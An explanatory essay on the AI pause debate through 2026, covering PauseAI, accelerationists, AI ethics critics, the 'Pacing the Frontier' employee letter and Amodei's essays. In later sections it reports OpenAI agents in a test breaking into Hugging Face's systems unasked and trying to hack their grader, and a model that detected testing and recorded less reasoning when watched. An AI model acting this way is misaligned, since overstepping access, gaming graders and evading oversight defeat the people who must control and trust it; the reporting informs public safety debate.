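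Nobody in these arguments cited a survey of whether effective altruists or AI safety staff oppose a pause. One commenter guessed that most effective altruists would reject a pause and also disapprove of the companies' racing. Elmore claimed that younger and less involved members liked the idea about as much as the general public does, and that the resistance came from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Votes on forum posts are a poor substitute for a poll, because readers also vote on style. A post in which Elmore told readers that they were selling out and needed to wake up finished with a score of 3 after about 60 people had voted, so many readers liked it and many didn't. On LessWrong, Petillo's joke about switching sides scored 78, but his earnest explanation of it scored only 25. Voters there were evidently not hostile to activism as such, since Joseph Miller's "Why I'm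 doing PauseAI" scored 113 and the warning against activism scored 17.

### Had attitudes moved by 2026?

The comments on PauseAI's fundraising appeal of June 2026 were friendlier than the answers to the student a year earlier. People who already like an organisation are more likely to read its appeals, and several of the commenters were PauseAI volunteers. But a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, also thought that losing PauseAI would harm the field. He said its French chapter had publicly challenged prominent sceptics, which an organisation like his would have found difficult, and he valued having both insiders and outsiders. He also thought people now risked little by speaking up for a pause, because the leading companies and some of their employees had recently begun to talk about slowing down.

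He was puzzled, though, that the Future of Life Institute had collected far more signatures than PauseAI had for a similar statement. People seemed to agree with the demand but avoid the organisation. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, put much of this down to money. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, while PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. But Fournes conceded that figures such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately kept some distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle. He also conceded that one could call this an example of advocacy having lower status than research, which gives some support to the status argument of 2025.

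Many of the doubts raised in June were about how PauseAI ran its campaign. One sympathetic reader had not donated because the group didn't operate in the US or China, where companies build frontier AI. This reader guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a treaty was about three times as likely to come about if American policymakers proposed it rather than Australian ones. Researchers had accused PauseAI of exaggerating the danger, but a supporter who had marched in London that February accused it of hiding the danger, because its speaker never mentioned extinction. The same supporter corrected the appeal's claim that people worried about AI's present harms had come round to a pause at the assembly after the march. The organisers had agreed on that demand beforehand.

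Another commenter passed on a fear from a private group chat that more skilful operators would capture the political support a mass movement gathered. AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, use it to block rivals and continue their own research. The commenter did not think this was a good enough reason to stop campaigning. Fournes argued that a precise demand is harder to capture than general anger about AI. But the director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join his chapter care much less about extinction than about other complaints.

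The most personal objection came from Dave Kasten. Elmore had repeatedly attacked him online, partly for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He refused to donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, or to PauseAI as long as it kept a similar name and played down the two groups' shared history. But he had told others that donating to PauseAI US made sense if it suited their values. A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore for telling people that it is wrong to work at an AI company. One reader looked through her posts because of the argument and liked many of them.

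PauseAI had warned in the appeal that it would run out of money in October. During the discussion, Fournes announced a donation that would fund it for another two months, and said it would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he urged everyone who worked in AI safety to drop what they were doing and contact journalists and politicians. There is no record of how many did. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an EA Forum post from the same year, complained that almost no major AI safety organisation had worked on activism or building coalitions. Only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fewer than work in AI safety.

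## How do accelerationists and AI ethics scholars respond?

Most AI safety researchers who avoid PauseAI share its fear that AI could kill everyone. Accelerationists and many AI ethics scholars think this fear is misplaced. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster, while these scholars want governments to restrain companies because of the harm their products already cause.

### The accelerationists' badge

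Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter at the end of May 2022, ten months before the pause letter. Know Your Meme reproduces the first posts, in which one founder says he has "invented a new philosophy with the boys". Another founder, who posted as Beff Jezos, already had "e/acc" in his display name. The tag imitated those of earlier Twitter groups inspired by the British philosopher Nick Land, such as "u/acc" for unconditional accelerationism, and "effective" was a dig at effective altruism. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a record of a live conversation three weeks before the pause letter, Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

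The movement therefore didn't start as a response to the pause campaign, although the campaign gave it a clearer opponent. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* argues that accelerationists were reacting to the strange sight of technologists asking for limits on their own work. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among the well-known people who added the tag to their profiles. According to Roose in *The Automation Race*, hundreds of AI enthusiasts packed a three-storey San Francisco nightclub in November 2023 to celebrate this vision of the future, with the musician Grimes as DJ. Two months earlier, Holly Elmore had counted 25 people at her protest outside Meta, though it is easier to get people to attend a party than a protest.

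Like ⏸️, the tag takes no effort to type. But a founder seeking funding may gain something by displaying the same tag as two famous investors, and the pause symbol offers no comparable reward. If so, "e/acc" is weaker evidence of sincerity, although nobody seems to have tested whether investors notice. Jezos risked little at first because he was anonymous. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer.

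The e/acc tag also leaves much of a person's view on policy unclear. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a post on the blog Turing Church, says its writer looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none, but is more moderate in practice than his libertarian principles imply. An e/acc co-founder who goes by Bayeslord insisted that e/acc supports work on alignment.

### Why accelerationists oppose a pause

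*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos published in July 2022, sets out the founders' theory. He starts from physics, claiming that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of capturing it. He then borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Markets, he argues, let people try many things at once, while regulators suppress variety and have incomplete information about a system too complicated to predict. He adds that corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below it. He concludes that markets should find the uses of a new technology.

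A reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if physics favoured some future, that wouldn't make it a good one. The argument from variety has a separate weakness, because selection discards failures while the rest of the population survives, and human extinction would leave no survivors.

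Andreessen makes a simpler argument, based on lives lost rather than physics. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that he applied this to any pause. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reposted its podcast episode on the manifesto on 1 January 2026.

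The word "murder" makes this easy to dismiss, but the cost of delay could be enormous. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a one-year pause postpones this benefit by a year. The pause then costs 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, it saves as many lives as it costs, on average, if it reduces the chance of extinction by

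6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the pause would have to reduce the risk by 0.375 percentage points. The shares are invented, and the calculation ignores future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution. But it shows why both sides can take the same deaths seriously. Someone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by one percentage point should support the pause, even if millions of people died who could have been saved. Andreessen (2023), in *AI Will Save the World*, dismissed the idea of software that decides to kill people as something from the movies, and if the risk is zero, any delay only does harm.

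A columnist for Fortune (2023) answered the manifesto by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and whether the lives AI might end should count too. Pause campaigners do exempt narrow medical tools, but an accelerationist can answer the first question by saying that the biggest medical advances will come from the general systems a pause would forbid. The second question concerns the real disagreement. On the EA Forum, a user with ⏸️ in his name put it to PauseAI's critics more personally, asking what chance of death they would accept for a shot at immortality or utopia, and whether their answer would change if the choice were a game of Russian roulette.

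Some supporters of a pause want the benefits Andreessen promises. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (October 2026), began studying biology alongside her astrophysics degree because she hoped to extend human life. She has put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years.

The accelerationists' other main argument is about power. Verdon told Forbes that AI must not end up "in the hands of a single company". Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition (Fortune, July 2023). The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, and the "bootleggers" stood to get rich if it became illegal. He argues that people who sincerely worry about AI are similarly helping big companies get rules that keep out competitors. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial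 interest in the outcome.

This is a good argument against licensing schemes that only large companies can afford to comply with, but a pause on frontier training would stop the leading companies first. Somebody would still have to enforce the pause, and the accelerationists have a stronger case on this point. PauseAI UK imagines that once researchers have solved alignment, an international agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement, which would give one institution a great deal of power. As a safeguard, any sufficiently large group of countries could veto deployment. This would do more to reassure governments that fear being left out than libertarians who distrust governments.

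### "Doomers" and "decels"

Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. According to The New Atlantis, they use the word for anyone passive and overcautious about the future, and their typical example was a comfortable employee of a big technology company. The label therefore covers many people who have never asked for a pause. The critic at 404 Media expected to be called a decel just for saying that Andreessen was attacking a straw man.

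"Doomer" means somebody who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, the Forbes profile of Verdon, quotes him calling doomers "instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline". But the word has spread beyond accelerationists. The technology writer Molly White, who criticises both e/acc and effective altruism in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, gives "AI doomers" as another name for AI safety advocates.

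Both labels describe a temperament, which lets people dismiss an argument without answering it. A commenter on *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an EA Forum discussion, complained that accelerationists portray worried people as "weak, effeminate, neurotic, and fearful", then accused accelerationists of a "fetishistic submission to AI". Another forum contributor described e/acc as a coalition of the naive and the "basically evil". Some campaigners prefer to joke about doom. One of Huck's photographs shows protesters with a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)", named after the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, with segments that include "Everyone Dies" and "We're OK".

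Jezos wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and critics took this to mean that he didn't mind if AI killed everybody. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, called this a smear, saying that Jezos values consciousness and doesn't expect AI to destroy it. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether markets alone will produce AI that serves people. That disagreement is more useful because it is at least partly about evidence.

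Grimes, who was friendly with the founders, told them in March 2023 that their talk was making people at non-profits panic and "agitate for government regulation". If she was right, accelerationists were winning supporters for their opponents, much as Will Petillo's April Fool joke about PauseAI and e/acc switching sides suggested.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They warned that language models string words together without understanding them, and that making the models ever larger harms people and the environment. All four rejected the letter in a joint statement, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published on 31 March. They accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype".

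Some AI ethics scholars argued that describing software as a powerful "digital mind" makes people trust it too much and shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the software itself. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, for drawing attention to imagined dangers. They wrote that companies were meanwhile exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were accumulating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and the workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

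Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Bender was glad the letter asked about machines spreading propaganda, but called the questions that followed "unhinged" hype that helped companies sell their products.

The complaint that the letter addressed none of the current harms is slightly too strong. The text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) includes the question of whether to automate away all the jobs and the statement that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The four scholars quoted that phrase with approval and also supported the letter's proposal to label synthetic media. But the letter presented these mostly as future problems, and it did not mention the workers or the data that companies had taken. Several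 signatories whom the MIT students interviewed shared the scholars' worries, though this is a weaker defense of the letter than of the signatories themselves.

A pause would also have done little about most of the problems the scholars list. Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have left every existing chatbot, border surveillance system and content-filtering job in place. Someone who objects to the products already on sale has no particular reason to stop only the next model. According to Fortune, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks generative AI has no positive use at all. In that respect, she is harsher than most people who want a pause.

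The scholars, however, rejected the idea that ever larger models are inevitable. They wrote that the race was a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", which a PauseAI speaker could also say. The philosopher Emile Torres has gone further, coining with Gebru the acronym TESCREAL for a family of futurist ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. The two argue that followers of these ideologies use the threat of extinction to justify harmful projects. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres traced e/acc to the same family. Torres rejects the philosophy behind much of the pause campaign but evidently still wants companies to stop, having posed in a "Stop AI" t-shirt.

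### Executives who could have paused themselves

Many people distrusted the letter because of who had signed it. Elon Musk was the best-known signatory, and the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, which was building its own models. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Spinellis objected that the letter would mainly restrain OpenAI, whose GPT-4 set the limit, and give other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up.

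Spinellis was right about the effect. A rule against exceeding GPT-4 would not have held back a company that was still far behind it, so an executive there gave up little by signing. The rule would have weakened the market leader, which is almost the reverse of Andreessen's complaint.

The usual defence is that no company can pause alone without losing business to its rivals. A chief executive can sincerely want a rule for everybody and keep working until there is one, just as someone can favour a higher tax without sending the government extra money. The defence is reasonable, but an executive who never intends to stop could also use it. Musk had already incorporated xAI when the letter appeared, though he did not announce the company until July. That is compatible with either motive, so we can infer very little from his signature about what he wanted. We can infer even less from it about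 the professors on the list, who had no frontier models to stop training.

### The London march

Relations between the two camps had improved by the end of February 2026, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had founded Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. Transformer covered the march, in which roughly 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices around King's Cross, past Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so PauseAI UK probably couldn't have drawn as many people alone.

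The marchers had very different complaints. Many mentioned the environment, including data centres and their water use. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's Irina Tavera warned about autonomous weapons. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe, but still worried about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips.

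Few of these people were AI ethics scholars, and there is no sign that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had changed their minds. Campaigners with similar concerns did work with PauseAI on the march. Lurken said that both sides had good points and that nobody had to treat present and future harms as competing concerns.

The partners still disagree about who should decide. PauseAI wants a pause and hopes to get it through a treaty, while Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate. Climate campaigners have often asked for such assemblies, with little success. A binding assembly might choose a pause, but it might also choose licences, or faster development with better safeguards, and a British assembly could not bind American companies training models in the United States.

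They also rank the dangers differently. Lurken called the catastrophic scenarios "less likely but very serious", while PauseAI UK deliberately focuses on human-level and superhuman AI. It expects this focus to help it grow, because each advance in AI will frighten more people into joining.

### Does a wider coalition help the case for a pause?

Outside Google DeepMind, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". The organisers had agreed beforehand to demand a pause, but "slow down" was probably closer to what the crowd wanted. A halt to frontier training would help with some of the marchers' complaints much more than others.

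| Complaint | What a halt to frontier training would do | What might address it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Prevent more dangerous systems for as long as it held | The halt itself, or a solution to alignment |
| Use of artists' work without permission | Stop its use in new frontier models, but leave existing ones on sale | Copyright law and payment |
| Data centres' water and electricity | Reduce some demand, though running finished models also uses both | Planning rules |
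| Lost jobs | Slow further automation, but let firms use current models | Employment law and retraining |
| Corporate power | Perhaps little, since today's leaders would keep their products | Competition law |

A government could therefore satisfy much of the coalition without pausing AI development. If illustrators won payment and towns won the right to refuse data centres, some marchers might reasonably stop protesting. The demands were similarly ambiguous in the October walkout, when local organisers used "freeze" to mean several things.

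But the coalition brings PauseAI broader public support than it can easily get alone. A member of the European Parliament once told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. A politician like her needs voters who are angry about AI, and may not care much whether they are angry about water or extinction. The coalition also makes it harder to dismiss the campaign as a hobby for people who worry about science fiction. Transformer found that many marchers hadn't followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the organisers had reached beyond people who follow AI news.

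The coalition probably strengthens the demand to restrain AI companies but makes the demand for a pause vaguer. PauseAI UK knows it will face pressure to soften its message, and is glad that its name commits it to one policy. But the name doesn't commit its partners, and Pull the Plug left the pause out of the invitation to its own march in December.

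## Why did people inside AI companies begin to call for a slower pace?

In February 2026, the same month PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through London, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI already had a similar exception. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework that let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

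Both companies had made their caution depend on their rivals. The San Francisco marchers tried to use this in March, when they asked every chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. Anthropic came fairly close to such a promise in June. Its *When AI builds itself* described how staff were handing over more and more of AI development to AI, and the company proposed that the leading firms find a coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's critical essay, calls this proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

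### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a group of 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

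The 2026 letter's signatories wanted tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This made the letter easier to sign for people who disagreed about almost everything else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Another, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, didn't know what the tools should look like and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. A third, Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. The signatories mostly disagreed about questions the letter left open, whereas many who signed the 2023 letter had disagreed with its text.

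They were a small minority of the workforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count that Andrew Trask had made on the first evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

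Trask searched the page for company names, so the figures are approximate. The other 96% weren't necessarily opposed, since some may not have seen the letter before it came out. A fair number of Meta employees also signed, but Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent. Senior people were more likely to sign than the rest. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 signatories.

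People could sign anonymously, and nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories did. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list on GitHub, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. A hesitant employee can learn from an anonymous signature that somebody in the industry agrees, but not whether it is someone they work with. One well-known OpenAI employee appeared as "roon", his online pseudonym. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

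OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These endorsements make a signature weaker evidence of courage, because an Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company, which rarely harms a career. But some people probably signed before they knew that their employers would approve, and the 267 who withheld their names evidently saw some reason to stay anonymous.

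### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon gave up far more to make his view known. He resigned from Anthropic in early September, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes his warning to the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". By Michael Spence's reasoning, his resignation is a strong signal that he was sincere, because few people who didn't mean it would give up so much. It doesn't show that his warning was correct.

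News of Coxon's resignation reached people who had probably never heard of the letter. Hanania writes in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that he realised something had changed when he saw Coxon on Fox and CNN. A guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentioned that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about Coxon. But by resigning, Coxon gave up whatever influence he had over how Anthropic trains its models, while the letter's signatories kept theirs.

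A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

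He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

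Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Donald Trump refused any slowdown, and Beijing called the idea a tactic from a "Cold War playbook".

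Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had delayed Anthropic's next big training run and wanted Congress to pass five kinds of rule, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied a few hours later, with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

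### How does pacing differ from a pause?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows" what pacing means. He takes it to mean choosing how fast development goes, which could mean speeding up as well as slowing down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. On that definition, a pause is the strictest form of pacing. The proposals people made in 2026 were much milder than PauseAI's treaty.

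| | PauseAI's treaty | The July letter | Amodei's two essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All governments, through an international agency | The US government, by supporting work on tools | Anthropic alone on some steps, then other companies, Congress and foreign governments |
| What stops | Training of general systems above roughly GPT-4's level | Nothing yet | Use of a much stronger new model to improve its successors; training or release of models that regulators judge too dangerous |
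| For how long | Until somebody can guarantee safety | The letter names no period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model at first, longer if an agency decides |
| What triggers it | The treaty itself, as soon as it takes effect | A later decision that a slowdown is necessary | A big rise in capability, or missing evidence of safety |

Under the letter's proposal, companies could carry on until someone decided to use the new tools. The signatories did not say who would make that decision or what would prompt it.

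Of Amodei's proposals, the checkpoints described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* come closest to a pause. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer could not advance or sell it without evidence of specific safety properties. If nobody could produce that evidence, development beyond the checkpoint would stop for as long as it would under PauseAI's treaty. But PauseAI would set the limit at the level of a model from 2023, while Amodei would set his checkpoints ahead of today's models. The effect of the checkpoints would depend on how strict the evidence had to be.

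Amodei insists that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the second essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" matters more to the marchers than "infeasible", because an executive who only feared losing to rivals could safely promise to stop if they all stopped. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspected that the answer was no.

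### Vindication or dilution?

Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the letter's signatories also wanted companies to write shared safety rules and governments to build up oversight, and neither task required stronger models. More than three years after that letter, the July signatories, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace.

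People who had long wanted a halt mostly treated the letter as progress and asked for more. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* says the employees had "effectively called on the US to build a pause button". Its author had recommended the same thing for most of the time he spent writing a book on the industry, but then decided that it appealed mainly because nobody could object to it. He now wants to stop the whole effort to build machines that can replace human workers.

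Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went through the letter clause by clause and accused its signatories of "softpedaling". He approved of their admission that AI could outrun human control. But he thought engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin a joint statement by saying it might improve commutes. Thezvi thought Soares was right about the danger but too harsh on the letter, because with stronger wording it would have lost signatures and the support of companies.

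The second essay had a similar reception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called it a step in the right direction. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country could make the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes. Lifland thinks that would take many years and that the US lead is much shorter.

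Campaigners also use the insiders' words. The organisers of the October walkout, for example, quoted Amodei while asking for a freeze that he rejects. Someone who hears that even the head of Anthropic wants to slow down may take PauseAI more seriously, but may also conclude that the companies are handling the problem.

### What did the companies actually stop?

OpenAI had begun a pause of its own before Amodei's essay, holding back its largest planned training run until late August 2026 while it tightened security and ran more safety tests. 80,000 Hours calls this admirable, but points out that OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September even though testers had said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. The testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone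 was reading it.

Later that month, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was again pausing, this time halting training and many uses of its most capable models after its agents had misbehaved online, and that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was broader than anything Anthropic announced. It was also a response to accidents, whereas the signatories and Amodei had argued for slowing down to allow more time before dangerous models existed.

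Anthropic's delay is closer to what they had in mind. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. It also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. But smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic released new models in September and November.

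Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. He was more impressed by Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later in Lifland's model. It would arrive about two months later with the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose. A short wait can matter more than a longer one-off delay because it recurs with every new model. These are median results from very uncertain simulations, and the people who ran them favour a much longer halt.

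Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The 2023 letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" to avoid this problem. There is some independent reason to believe Anthropic. In its stock market filing of 26 October, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could confirm such claims, but according to thezvi, companies have so far not given them full employee access.

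### Why did it happen in 2026?

The best-supported explanation for the July letter is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The signatories give this reason in the letter, and Anthropic was already making the same argument in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. Employees could see this in their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find. Outsiders have to rely heavily on figures from the companies, which gain customers and investors when people believe that their models are powerful. But staff who were exaggerating to help sales would be unlikely to ask for government tools to slow the product down.

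The July incident does more to explain the calls for a slower pace in September than those in July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only about a week before the July letter appeared, which left little time to draft a text and gather more than a thousand signatures, though the news may have persuaded some people to sign. In September, Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious failures, so he wasn't just criticising a competitor.

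There is less evidence for outside pressure. The marchers had asked for a commitment in March, and Anthropic proposed something similar in June, but neither Amodei nor the signatories who published their reasons credit protesters, and they preferred a word that distinguished them from the pause campaign. Pressure from the wider public is more plausible. Jasmine Sun, the guest on ChinaTalk, thought that politicians were still talking mainly about data centres in mid-August, and that anger about data centres then merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. Coxon's resignation was on national television in the week before Amodei published. The coverage may have affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened, but Anthropic's position had been moving towards a slower pace since June.

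Critics also suspect commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81.3 billion in November and was the largest in history. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Coordinated limits could also protect companies that are already ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the signatures. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

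If companies called for a slowdown mainly to protect a lead, the companies that were behind should have objected. Zuckerberg more or less did, but Musk, whose company was also behind, said that Amodei was right. Anthropic's large share of the signatures is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern, because the company has a lead to protect and also attracts people who worry about AI. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the letter, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote. Executives can be sincere and still choose the kind of slowdown that harms their company least.

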